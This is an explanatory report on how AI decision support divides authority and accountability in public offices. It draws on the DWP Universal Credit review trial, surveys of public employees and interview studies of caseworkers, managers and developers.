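# Who Decides and Who Answers When AI Supports Decisions in Public Organisations

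## Decision support in public offices: the basic terms

Public organisations use AI and older statistical systems to help officials make decisions about individual cases, such as who receives a benefit or which family a social worker visits first. *Decision support* means any such system that gives a score, flag, summary or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Staff and managers commonly say that these systems help people rather than replace them, and that a person still makes the final decision. This description is the *support framing*. How well it fits depends on what "the decision" covers, as a current trial in the British benefits system shows.

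In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British welfare system, confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help pick Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low incomes. The review, called a Targeted Case Review, checks whether a claimant gets the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that it may find an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. DWP's spokesperson, quoted in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, promised that decisions on selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff", but this promise covers only decisions made after the model has helped select a claim.

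The department's position has changed quickly. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In October 2026 another minister, answering a question about AI and fraud referrals, said the department does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the trial, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" leaves room for indirect referrals. According to *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023), a claimant's failure to respond is enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud. If that rule still holds, a claim that the model picks for review can reach the fraud investigators just because the claimant did not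 respond.

### Selecting, preparing, recommending, deciding

Selecting means choosing which cases get attention at all. The model in the trial helps with this, and selection places a burden on claimants whatever an official decides afterwards. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that even a review that leaves a benefit unchanged, or raises it, is likely to distress someone who lives on it. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) puts the number of claims reviewed at over a million between the programme's start in 2022 and March 2025. IBTimes UK reports that research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a group at York Law School, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. Much of the burden therefore falls on people whose payments were right. This is also the best argument for the trial, since a model that selected more accurately would subject fewer of them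 to review.

Selection can also direct help to people who need it. Another DWP model picks out child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. DWP estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

When a claim is reviewed, someone has to prepare the information. The Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* describes agents who help claimants supply evidence of their circumstances. Some of these agents work for DWP and others for a contractor, TP (formerly Teleperformance). A contractor's employee may therefore gather the evidence, although DWP says a member of its own staff makes the decision. Software can also prepare the information. A language model that summarises a long case file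 affects which facts the official reads first and which they never read.

A recommendation goes further and proposes an outcome. DWP describes the trial model as a way to prioritise claims, and a priority list does not propose what a reviewer should conclude. Still, a reviewer who knows that a model picked the claim has been given a hint. DWP has addressed this problem in its Universal Credit Advances Model, which is already in use and scores requests for an early first payment by their risk of fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, high-risk requests are mixed with a randomly drawn control group and sent to an employee, who sees no score and does not learn that a model sent the request. This removes most of the implied recommendation from the flag. DWP did not say in its November statements whether it will also withhold this information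 from reviewers in the new trial.

Deciding means settling the case with legal effect. In a review, an official may leave the payment alone, change it or end the claim, and DWP may then recover past overpayments or, in some cases, prosecute. When DWP says that AI supports decisions, its claim is only about this last step, deciding.

### Authority, discretion, responsibility, accountability

*Decision authority* is the recognised and usable power to settle a case, including the power to depart from what the AI recommends. An *override* is a final decision that departs from that recommendation. The power must be usable as well as recognised, because an official can hold a power on paper but lack the time, information or backing from managers to use it. The DWP reviewer has formal authority over the outcome of a reviewed claim but, as far as the public description shows, none over which claims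 are chosen for review.

*Discretion* is the freedom that rules leave an official to judge an individual case. An official can have authority with hardly any discretion. If a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, for example, the reviewer settles the claim but cannot waive the limit. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP distinguishes fraud from a claimant's honest error by whether there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent. Officials have more discretion here, and two careful officials could reach different answers. The data scientists who build a selection model have broader latitude. They decide which characteristics of a claim the model uses and how high a score prompts a check. These decisions apply to all claims at once, but the data scientists have no authority to settle any of them.

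*Responsibility* means being the one to whom a decision and its consequences are properly attributed. People can dispute it even when no AI is involved. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, DWP sometimes classes the overpayment as the claimant's error. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, has objected since 2018-19 that these are official errors because DWP's own records already hold the information. The disputed overpayments came to £62 million in the benefits measured for 2025-26. When a model selects or scores claims, it becomes one more candidate for responsibility in such disputes.

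*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The people who hold this duty often don't decide individual cases. DWP names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the senior responsible owner of the advances model. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that Peter Schofield, then the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, wrote to MPs about the model's results. Both answer for the system, while other staff decide the individual requests. Accountability can also be shared. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that DWP wants a culture of accountability for fraud and error at all levels, because jobcentre staff who check identities and teams who design the software both affect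 whether payments are correct. The aim is sensible, but a duty that everyone shares is hard to enforce against any one person.

A reviewer may be in the opposite position from the permanent secretary and have to defend a result that a model largely shaped. *Accountability-authority asymmetry* means that a worker answers for outcomes that the AI system has partly or wholly decided. Whether the Universal Credit trial creates this asymmetry will depend on practical matters, such as how easily a reviewer can close a review that the model prompted and how much of the model's reasoning the reviewer can see.

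### Three arrangements

An AI system can take part in a public office's decision in three ways. It may advise while an official decides, in effect decide while an official confirms, or decide alone. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier schemes that draw similar distinctions between AI that suggests, AI that offloads and AI that supersedes human judgement. Lawyers often use a coarser division. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, distinguishes automated decisions with some human input from those with none, which puts advising and confirming in the same category.

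That coarser division hides the boundary that is hardest to see from outside, between an official who weighs the AI's advice and one who merely confirms it. In both cases, the decision on file carries an official's name. The difference is whether the official examined the case and could have decided otherwise. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn advice into a decision without anyone having planned it.

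Counting how often officials agree with a model does not show whether they check its output, because officials who agree with a good model may have checked every case. According to the permanent secretary's figures, reported by Civil Service World, DWP agents reviewed and then rejected around 7,000 requests flagged as high-risk by the advances model over three years. Calculating how often agents departed from the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved, and DWP withholds the frequency and scale of the model's use from its public record.

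The same record contains an example of a decision made without an official. DWP writes that humans make all payment decisions and that there is no automated decision-making. Yet it also compares the time taken for flagged requests with the time taken for requests that are "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if "decision" means a decision on a request that some control has flagged. This matters little to claimants, since few would object to prompt payment and data protection law has its own conditions for significant decisions made without a person. It matters a good deal for the definition, because a department can truthfully say that a person makes every refusal while software handles much of the rest.

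Even a correct label for the arrangement omits details. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, which an official can question in quite different ways.

### What is particular to public decisions

A private lender can turn a customer away because it has lent enough that month, but a benefits official must follow legislation that fixes who is eligible for each benefit and how to calculate the amount. The National Audit Office treats any payment at a different rate as irregular because it does not conform with Parliament's intentions. The Comptroller and Auditor General qualified DWP's accounts for 2025-26 on those grounds, the 38th year of such qualifications.

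In most democratic systems, administrative law also requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and communicate them to the people affected, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. Those people can usually appeal. DWP states that claimants can appeal against decisions on advances in the ordinary way, with no separate process for the model. Public bodies differ from private firms in degree, since firms must also obey discrimination law and often have to handle complaints.

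These protections apply mainly to the final decision. A claimant whose payment falls after a review can ask why and can appeal. Claimants are least able to contest the choice to review their claim, although the AI influences that step most. They can find out much less about why it was made, because DWP says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. People who knew the criteria could arrange their claims to avoid them.

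Legislation never removes judgement altogether. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of how frontline officials use the judgement left to them. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers face more cases than they can handle properly, under rules that do not quite fit the person in front of them. They cope through routines such as rationing their time, sorting people into types and deciding whose story deserves a second look. These routines add up to the policy that citizens actually experience, whatever the legislature wrote. On this account, choosing where to direct attention was always part of frontline discretion, so a model that ranks claims for review takes over work that officials did themselves.

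In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers change who exercises discretion in public offices. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official meets the citizen and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case, but through a digital form that fixes which questions to ask and which answers count. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes the routine cases, and the people who design the system and turn the statute into code make the important choices. Rystrøm and colleagues summarise this last stage by saying that discretion has moved from officials' case-by-case judgement into the software.

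Bovens and Zouridis had in mind rules written by people. Machine learning complicates their account because a model's designers choose the data, the inputs and the threshold, but the training process produces the rule that ranks each claim. DWP trained the advances model on the outcomes of past requests, which presumably include refusals by frontline officials. If so, the model retains some of those officials' judgement, although no current official exercises it and the model's designers may not be able to state it.

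### How common decision support is

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the answers date from March 2025, so they probably understate present use. About 74% of respondents had used some form of AI at work, including 63% who still did and 11% who had stopped. Most respondents (68%) had used generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Decision-support tools were much less common outside South Africa.

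| Region | Had used any AI at work | Had used decision-support AI | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 61% | 25% | 36% |
| European Union (seven countries) | 74% | 26% | 19% |
| United States | 74% | 32% | 32% |
| South Africa | 91% | 62% | just over 50% |

South Africans made up a quarter of the sample and raised the totals. Without them, the share who had used any AI falls to about 69%, and the share who had used decision support falls from about 36% to about 28%. Use of decision-support tools also varied by occupation. In healthcare, 49% had used them, compared with 19% in social welfare and housing, the field closest to the Universal Credit case. The 19% figure is based on 188 people.

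None of these percentages describes a national workforce. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a paid-survey website whose members may be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. They ran the survey only in English, including in Poland and Italy, and did not weight the answers to match the public workforce. The definition of decision-support AI printed in the paper refers to systems that support medical decisions, although a third of the respondents worked in education. If respondents outside healthcare saw that wording, some may have answered no about tools that do support their decisions. The category is also narrower than decision support as defined here, because a caseworker who has a chatbot summarise a case file counts in the survey as a user of generative AI.

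Surveys of employees can also miss decision support that employees do not know they are using, and better sampling would not fix this. An official who handles advance requests at DWP does not learn which of them a model referred, and so could honestly report never having used decision support.

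## What frontline staff say in interviews

Interviews are better than surveys at showing what public employees mean when they say AI supports them. Caseworkers and social workers use the word "support" for at least four arrangements: AI does the paperwork, handles the simple cases, offers a second opinion, or makes a recommendation that a person then signs. Workers keep nearly all the decision authority when AI does the paperwork, but may keep very little when they sign its recommendations.

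### The studies

Most of the evidence comes from five small studies of welfare and social work. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) probably contains the oldest interviews, which were held in Denmark. It describes a workshop at which caseworkers from various public services discussed a fictional jobseeker with arthritis and early signs of depression. They voted on which decisions in her case a hypothetical AI tool might make or advise on. The researchers then interviewed job-centre staff and sat in on six meetings between caseworkers and citizens. Denmark already had an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment, but caseworkers struggled to see its value.

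For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed practitioners in British and American children's services, where software flags or scores children who may be at risk. Of the three tools they worked with, one followed rules written by people and two had learned from data. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) examines a Swedish system that recommends whether a jobseeker should join Prepare and Match, a programme of training or guidance from an outside provider. The paper quotes few caseworkers and draws heavily on agency documents, so it is a better guide to the rules caseworkers worked under than to their opinions.

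*Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with British social work professionals, but only five were frontline staff, and four of those had little experience of AI at work. The most recent of the five studies is a master's thesis, *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025). It draws on interviews with ten people, too few to provide strong evidence, but some of them work in offices that have automated far more than the others.

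| Study | Country and service | Participants | Date of fieldwork | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flügge and colleagues | Denmark, job placement | 35–40 caseworkers at the workshop; four caseworkers and a manager in the main interviews | October 2019 to autumn 2020 | Imagined |
| Snow | UK and US, children's services | 13 practitioners on four sites | Before January 2021 | In everyday use on two sites, not yet on the other two |
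| Berman and colleagues | Sweden, employment service | 15 people, about half of them caseworkers | 2021 | In use |
| Wassall and colleagues | UK, social work | 13 people, five of them frontline staff | February–March 2023 | Mostly imagined |
| Huynh | Estonia and Denmark, welfare benefits and services | Ten people, two of them managers | December 2024 to May 2025 | In use, plus an imagined future |

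Only Huynh's interviews took place after many public employees had started using generative AI. The other interviews were about risk scores, statistical profiling and AI as the participants imagined it.

### Four meanings of "support"

The British social workers wanted help with paperwork. Six of the thirteen participants suggested using AI to find services for clients. One described looking for a counsellor who worked with 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and took referrals from the right borough, information that might be on an obscure page of a website. Others wanted software to sort their inboxes or transcribe conversations. With these uses, the worker would still assess the client and decide the case.

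Clerical work can involve judgement, though. One social worker was glad to be copied into many emails because they helped in keeping track of families, and feared that families would talk less freely if software transcribed every word. Writing decision letters can also involve judgement. In the Danish family law agency that Huynh studied, the system fills in the letter in advance, but staff can rewrite it and so control the stated reasons. In Sweden, according to Berman and colleagues, the system also drafts the explanation for the jobseeker, but caseworkers are instructed not to change it, so they have to present reasons that software wrote.

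Letting AI handle the simple cases transfers more authority to it. Estonia grants some family allowances automatically when parents register a birth. For parental benefit, software calculates the amount from state records and sends the parents an offer. A specialist told Huynh that a team of 70 manages around 200,000 family benefit applications a year. Staff deal with missing data, families from abroad and other exceptions. They have no say in a routine case unless something goes wrong, and they mostly learn of errors from complaints or periodic checks. Once, ten people called within an hour to report a problem, and staff found 2,000 similar cases, all of which they had to correct even though none of them had made the original decisions.

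Someone also has to decide which cases are simple. At the Danish workshop, 9 of the 23 people who voted on the question would have let an algorithm decide whether to request the jobseeker's medical records, and the other 14 would have taken its advice. The caseworkers whom Flügge and colleagues interviewed afterwards made the step sound harder. A caseworker has to choose the right moment, because doctors may still be working out a diagnosis and a jobseeker may take the request as a sign of distrust. One of Huynh's interviewees, who works with people leaving prison or struggling with addiction, said her clients often don't know that they have a big problem until she talks to them. If they chose the automated route because they thought their cases were normal, that could make things worse.

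Workers who treat the tool as a second opinion still make the decision themselves. Snow classified 13 practitioners by how they described using their tool. Nine combined it with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing", five ignored it and one deferred to it (two people fell into two groups). One of the nine said that a high risk score on a case already marked for no response prompted another look, though not necessarily a different decision. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social service practitioners, contains similar accounts. One worker said that the way the tool categorised a client's issues pushed them to "think more", and another called it a "readily-available supervisor". Junior workers particularly appreciated the guidance, but they may also find it the hardest to reject, since people are used to doing what a supervisor suggests.

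Danish caseworkers also saw a second opinion as a way to win arguments. Medical assessments cost money and need a manager's approval, so advice from an AI system would strengthen a caseworker's request for one. It could also help persuade jobseekers. One caseworker imagined telling a jobseeker that most people in the same situation had benefited from the proposed internship. This support increases the caseworker's authority over both the manager and the jobseeker, and the jobseeker may find it hard to argue with statistics about other people.

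Another caseworker at the workshop wanted something like Clippy, the animated paperclip in early Microsoft Office, to point out that a jobseeker had failed to complete nine internships in a row. But this caseworker did not want the advice archived, adding "I am still the caseworker". An archived recommendation would let a manager ask later why the caseworker had ignored it, so leaving it unrecorded protects the caseworker's freedom to disagree. Leaving it unrecorded also deprives the jobseeker of evidence that might help in an appeal.

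Estonian employment consultants use a tool called OTT that scores each jobseeker's prospects. A consultant who finds a score too optimistic or too pessimistic must record a brief explanation. Huynh cites feedback data in which 93% rated the scoring accurate. Like any agreement rate, this figure does not show how carefully consultants examined the scores.

The last meaning is that a person signs. Swedish caseworkers formally make the decision about Prepare and Match, but in the version that Berman and colleagues studied, which ran until April 2023, under the guidelines they were to follow the system's recommendation in most cases. To admit someone the system had turned down, a caseworker had to contact a special working group and needed other people's agreement. Caseworkers saw a ranked list of ten factors, but not the estimated chance that the person would find work or how close the case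 was to the threshold. The agency also didn't show them its figures for the system's accuracy, which were 68% overall and 56% for young jobseekers. Caseworkers therefore lacked the information to judge when an override was justified. One called the system "a black box", and in interviews that the agency conducted, some were frustrated that they did not control their cases.

For Estonian work ability benefits, an official reviews the system's assessments on the first day of every month and approves or corrects them. The system has known faults, such as stopping payments when a job contract ends even though the person still qualifies on other grounds. An official who knows to look for these faults and can correct them directly has usable authority. Huynh's interviewee in this field estimated that 99% of the system's assessments were accurate. If so, the official has to stay alert through about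 99 correct assessments for every wrong one.

Even without AI, caseworkers do not make decisions entirely alone. Danish caseworkers rely on colleagues' notes and doctors' reports, and need a manager's approval for costly steps. A British social worker told Wassall and colleagues that a tool for big decisions might solve a problem that doesn't exist, because social workers already make those decisions jointly with managers, health services and the police. The social worker said the difficult decisions were the small everyday ones.

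### Who objects and who wants more

All thirteen participants in the British study rejected AI for decisions about clients, even in a supporting role. Some objected on principle, and others thought that no form could record what a social worker notices on entering a home. Past experience also contributed to their distrust. Several felt that managers had promised too much from technology before, and one recalled a national child protection system that was introduced around 2010 without social workers' involvement and failed. Many of their complaints were about rigid record-keeping software, not AI. Their rejection is therefore better evidence of their trust in the people who buy such systems than of how well current decision tools work. One participant suspected that such tools had already arrived "by stealth". In some councils, an algorithm inside the needs assessment turns a social worker's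 answers into an indicative care budget, and the participant did not know who had set the weights.

Workers with direct experience of a tool have objected too. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) studied child welfare workers in the United States who already had a decision tool and, according to Wassall and colleagues' summary, found that such workers can find the tool obstructive and treat it as an adversary. A practitioner in Snow's study went to a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. This practitioner had complained repeatedly about out-of-date data, saw no prospect of change and ignored the tool. A colleague who had joined a pilot to improve the data kept using the same tool despite its faults. These are only two people, but the difference between them suggests that acceptance depends partly on whether anyone acts on staff complaints.

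In *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Shorey (2025) argues that AI can make public administration jobs more stressful and increase workers' individual responsibility, partly because they have to correct its mistakes. The report gives an older example from Indiana, where online forms and a call centre replaced caseworkers' interviews with benefit applicants. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Many of them burned out and left. Shorey draws on news reports, documents and private meetings, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

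Estonian benefits staff were far more positive. They told Huynh that automation applies the same rules to everyone and makes fewer mistakes, and that most benefit decisions now take three to five days instead of several weeks. They generally wanted more automation. One family benefits specialist said that he and his colleagues usually care only whether a person has the right to money, not whether that person receives it. Staff who see their job this way lose little discretion when software takes over the calculation.

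Staff in social services, such as disability support and housing for homeless people, wanted AI to gather information and suggest actions but not to decide. Their cases rarely follow a pattern. They also understood equality differently from the benefits staff, who took it to mean applying the same rule to everyone. For social services staff, it meant giving each person the same care and respect, which might require treating people differently. The contrast is plausible, but Huynh's study included only three benefits staff, one of them a manager. Even the benefits staff wanted people to keep supervising the system. One specialist recalled mothers who kept receiving payments after their children passed the age limit of three, in some cases without the system detecting it.

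### Reasons that expire and reasons that last

Many of the reasons staff give for keeping decisions in human hands concern the software of their day, and some were already out of date when staff gave them. Practitioners in Snow's study distrusted their tools because they believed software could not use qualitative information, although both of the AI tools drew on case notes. Estonian officials said they had to process pensions by hand because many Soviet-era work records are in handwritten Russian, which their translation tools could not handle. AI models now routinely read and translate handwriting, so that reason has largely gone, although an office still has to buy and approve the software. The error that stopped work ability payments is an ordinary programming fault. One of Huynh's interviewees said that people cannot trust robots with every type of decision until robots are as intelligent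 as humans.

Several specialists in Huynh's study could not see clients' health records without the client's consent and official authorisation. The same legal restriction would apply to a more capable AI system.

Other objections concern facts that nobody has written down. An Estonian employment specialist learned by talking to a well-qualified client that the client was skipping interviews out of anxiety. Another noticed that a client smelled strongly, which might explain why no employer had hired them. A disability specialist who uses a wheelchair pointed out that the height of a kerb can matter a lot to a client and is hard for others to notice. These objections will probably weaken as AI becomes more capable, because it could ask better questions or examine photographs of a home. But one participant in the British study said that social workers worry about data collection because it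 makes people easier to watch.

Some of the reasons staff give for keeping decisions with people would apply even if the system never made a mistake. The most common is the relationship with the client. Two of Huynh's interviewees said that some people who come to them need someone to listen more than they need a service. This is a strong argument for human contact but a weaker one for human decisions, because a caseworker could listen and advise while software worked out the entitlement. A client might speak more freely to someone who could not impose a sanction.

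Staff sometimes use their authority to protect their relationship with clients. One specialist admitted giving new deadlines to clients who had missed one, without asking for the proof that the law requires, because the specialist knew they were going through a hard time and did not want to destroy their trust. In Denmark, a caseworker registered a woman with a cannabis problem as being on sick leave so that she could concentrate on treatment, although cannabis use alone did not justify lifting the usual requirements. A system that applied the rules perfectly would have refused both. Whether that is a fault in the system depends on one's view of leniency that varies with the caseworker. The benefits staff in Estonia would probably call such leniency unequal treatment.

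The same disagreement arises when staff think the rule itself is wrong. A child custody specialist told Huynh that new criteria for visiting rights sometimes favour parents who are violent or abuse drugs, and that staff can delay such cases while they gather evidence. The specialist thought full automation would force staff to do what politicians want instead of what is best for the child. Politicians could answer that voters elected them to write the rules. Greater accuracy would not settle this dispute, because it is about who should make the final decision.

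Staff in both of Huynh's groups thought that an official must be able to explain a refusal to the person affected. Benefits staff added that software that follows fixed rules can make this easier, because people sometimes struggle to explain their own decisions. A perfect system might therefore produce better reasons than an official could, but it would still be unclear who must defend those reasons when a client disputes them, and whether that person could change the result.

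A Danish caseworker compared relying on AI advice to navigating Copenhagen by GPS, and feared that caseworkers would lose some of their professional skill. Another thought that staff who got advice from a system would consult their colleagues less. The loss of skill becomes a more serious worry as AI improves, because caseworkers have much less reason to check a tool that is nearly always right than one that is often wrong. After some years, they may no longer be able to check it.

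### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews are good evidence of what staff mean by support, what worries them and how they describe their work, but poor evidence of how much they actually rely on a recommendation. One of Snow's interviewees said early on that even five warning flags from the tool would not guide her decision. Snow then gave her a fictional case in which the tool rated a child as high risk, although her own contact with the child had raised no concerns. The interviewee said she would investigate immediately because five flags were "very significant". Snow notes that this may have been caution about the child's safety rather than deference to the tool. Either way, her general account of her practice did not match her response to a specific case.

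The Danish votes had a similar weakness, since voters were judging an imagined tool and could assume it would work. At the workshop, 20 of 21 voters accepted AI advice on whether to start the jobseeker on a gentle internship, and 19 of 21 accepted it on whether an internship was going well. Support fell to 13 of 21 for advice on moving her to a less demanding internship on health grounds, and seven wanted no AI involvement at all. Flügge and colleagues warn against taking the votes at face value, because caseworkers were more doubtful once they talked through real cases.

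Staff also know which answer is expected of them. A practitioner in Snow's study said she and her colleagues had been told not to base decisions solely on the tool. After such an instruction, few people would tell an interviewer that they simply follow the score, and people affected by automation bias may not know that they do. The tools' designers had arranged the interviews, which gave participants another reason to sound like competent users.

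Concern about job security may also influence the answers. All ten of Huynh's interviewees said they did not fear that automation would replace them. But when Huynh asked about a more automated future, social service specialists worried that it would reduce demand for social workers and favour staff with a technical background. An argument for human judgement can be sound even if it also protects the speaker's job, but an interviewer has no way to tell how much job security motivates it.

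The people who agree to talk are also unusual. Huynh sent more than 900 emails to find ten participants and interviewed them in English, which put some public servants off. Wassall and colleagues recruited with help from the British Association of Social Workers, mostly through the personal contacts of its head of policy and research. Snow found local authorities reluctant to take part because of intense media scrutiny of such tools. A larger sample would reduce some of these problems, but not the gap between what people say in an interview and what they do under pressure. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues for ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among the staff they study, because time limits and scarce resources shape how staff make decisions.

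## What managers, policy staff and developers say in interviews

The people who commission, buy and build AI for public offices also say that it will support officials and that a person will make the final decision. Their statements are partly promises because, unlike most caseworkers, they can organise the work to make them true.

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews conducted between June and August 2025 with 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar organisations in the UK. It pays particular attention to special educational needs and disabilities, a service in which the law requires support to fit the individual child. One council participant said the council did not believe "at the moment" that AI should make decisions that affect benefit payments or claims, which leaves room for a change of policy when the tools improve.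 Another, stating a principle, never wanted AI to replace people where a decision depends on understanding someone's situation.

The participant with the firmer view described a near miss. A social worker had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, and the summary contained something completely different. She noticed because she read it, and the participant said the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand and does not include what the error was. It suggests that a human check requires knowledge of the case or time to open the original document. A colleague who relied on the summary later might have had neither. Nobody can say how often such errors get through, because councils rarely discuss error rates or near misses when they assess their AI tools.

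Participants in the special needs interviews were unsure who should manage the risks, or put things right, when an automated system influences a decision. They spoke of a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and the people with the authority or ability to act. This resembles accountability-authority asymmetry but is broader, since the person who lacks the power to act may be a manager or school leader. Participants reported the mismatch as a worry, and Lyu and colleagues describe no case in which someone took the blame for an AI error they could not have prevented.

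Managers may not know where AI enters a decision. Participants said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT, sometimes pasting in confidential case notes, and one said a council's ChatGPT traffic was growing by well over a thousand users a month. Another said the council's policy on responsible AI was full of jargon and "buried somewhere". A manager in such a council who says that AI only supports decisions can speak, at best, for the tools they know about.

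Some participants thought councils were too slow to adopt AI. One argued that a council can monitor an AI tool for bias but can't see the bias in a person's head. That is a good argument if someone does the monitoring. The same participant, who had designed an AI drafting tool, thought the biggest risk was not using AI, but also reported that parents feared their children's support plans would all start to look the same.

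### What managers hope to gain

*Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) reports interviews with 43 people inside or close to the Danish state: 11 senior policymakers, 17 middle managers and 15 senior consultants, some of whom worked for publicly owned companies. Roehl asked how automation affects good administration, meaning the rules and norms that keep official decisions correct and legitimate, such as equal treatment and the duty to give reasons. Many interviewees compared automation with paper files rather than with an ideal official. They considered paper error-prone and expected software to bring fewer mistakes, faster decisions and more equal treatment.

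The interviewees did not distinguish sharply between software that suggests a decision and software that makes one. Describing the software as decision support depends on that difference, though it may seem minor to an administrator who wants correct and timely decisions.

The interviewees disagreed about discretion. Some warned that software could remove judgement that the law requires officials to exercise. Others thought that officials sometimes have discretion only because legislators were careless, for example by not properly defining who counts as a citizen's partner. They thought automation would force the state to write clearer law. This could well help citizens, who would know how the rules apply to them. But someone still has to choose the definition, which will then determine the outcome for couples whose circumstances its drafters never considered.

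Only a few interviewees hinted at automation bias, and Roehl concluded that regular quality checks were underdeveloped. The interviews date from 2018 and 2019, and managers may have become more alert to the problem since. The interviewees did take explanation seriously. Several said they did not use machine learning to make decisions without an official, mainly because of the duty to give reasons. One manager's agency preferred decision trees, which split cases by a series of simple questions, because staff could document how the model reached its results.

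Managers in two small Swedish municipalities justified automating work on social assistance, the means-tested benefit of last resort, mainly by the time it would save. Researchers interviewed 17 managers and staff there in 2021. In one municipality, the software suggests decisions on applications. Caseworkers use the time saved to handle more applications, while job coaches meet new applicants, ideally within a day. The municipality now has fewer caseworkers and more coaches. In the other, the software mainly copies applications into the case-management system. Managers there told staff that the aim was to give them more time with clients, not to replace them. They set a target for caseworkers to spend 30% of their time on client contact.

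Both municipalities gave saving time as their justification, although only one of them had software that suggested decisions. AI can save time under almost any division of authority between official and software, so a manager who describes it as a time-saver has said very little about who decides.

### Decisions that come before the case

Before an official sees a score or recommendation, other people have made choices that limit what the official can do about it. Overriding the model changes the result in one case, but not what the model predicts, how many false alarms it raises or how long officials have to check its output.

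Someone has to decide what the model should predict. A child welfare model could predict another call to a child protection hotline or a child's removal from home, and it might rank families quite differently for each. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed six leaders, six developers and analysts, and four frontline managers and workers at three American public agencies. The frontline participants said they had no opportunity to influence what the tool predicted, or the rules on whether workers could use their discretion when it gave a score. One member of a research team had objected for years that agencies choose outcomes that matter to themselves, such as federal targets, over those that matter to the people they serve.

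Senior leaders can also stop a tool. One agency built a model to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment, but a director who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent doubted that it would have helped the director's own family. The manager of the development team thought the model would have rated the family as extremely low risk. The agency never used the tool. A director could block it because of a personal doubt, while a frontline worker with the same doubt could at most have raised it during a pilot.

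Designers also choose the data. A Danish policymaker told Roehl that the people who wrote the calculation rules for one benefit scheme relied on the national income database even though they knew its data were not always correct. Accepting some errors may have been sensible if the alternative was slower and no more accurate, but the official who later has to explain a wrong payment did not make that trade-off.

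Setting the score that triggers action involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. A low threshold might flag 200 claims and catch 40 frauds, with 160 false alarms. A higher threshold might flag 50 claims and catch 25 frauds, with 25 false alarms. An official who reviews the flagged claims can clear innocent claimants one by one, but cannot reduce how many are flagged or find the frauds that the model missed.

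In the Netherlands, developers often make this kind of choice. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers for *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*. Nearly all of them worked on social security. One developer's team discussed with a municipality how to measure the model's performance, but two of its members chose the final measures. A manager relied on technical colleagues to say when a model was good enough and called this "a bit of a grey area". Even a manager with technical training sometimes found the analysis of bias too complex to follow.

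Developers may lack the knowledge these choices require. An adviser in the same study questioned what it means for a fraud model to be right about someone who may just have been unable to fill in the forms properly. A social worker might know the answer, but developers said they had trouble getting useful input from the people who would use their models. One developer wanted training to remind users that "the decision is up to them". Such training could make officials more willing to reject a flag, but would give them no say over the threshold. Dankloff and colleagues also report that users often lack the technical skill to interpret a model, but this is a second-hand view because none of the 11 interviewees was a user.

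Technical staff who also know the organisation well may have the most influence. For *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mahroof, Weerakkody and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 operational managers and analysts in one large public institution. They found tensions between three groups: operational managers, analysts who serve the whole organisation, and increasingly influential "hybrid" analysts, who combine technical skill with knowledge of the institution. Hybrid analysts could supply the practical knowledge that the Dutch developers lacked, but the researchers warn against relying on them too heavily and recommend that institutions develop these skills more widely.

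### Buying a tool and writing the contract

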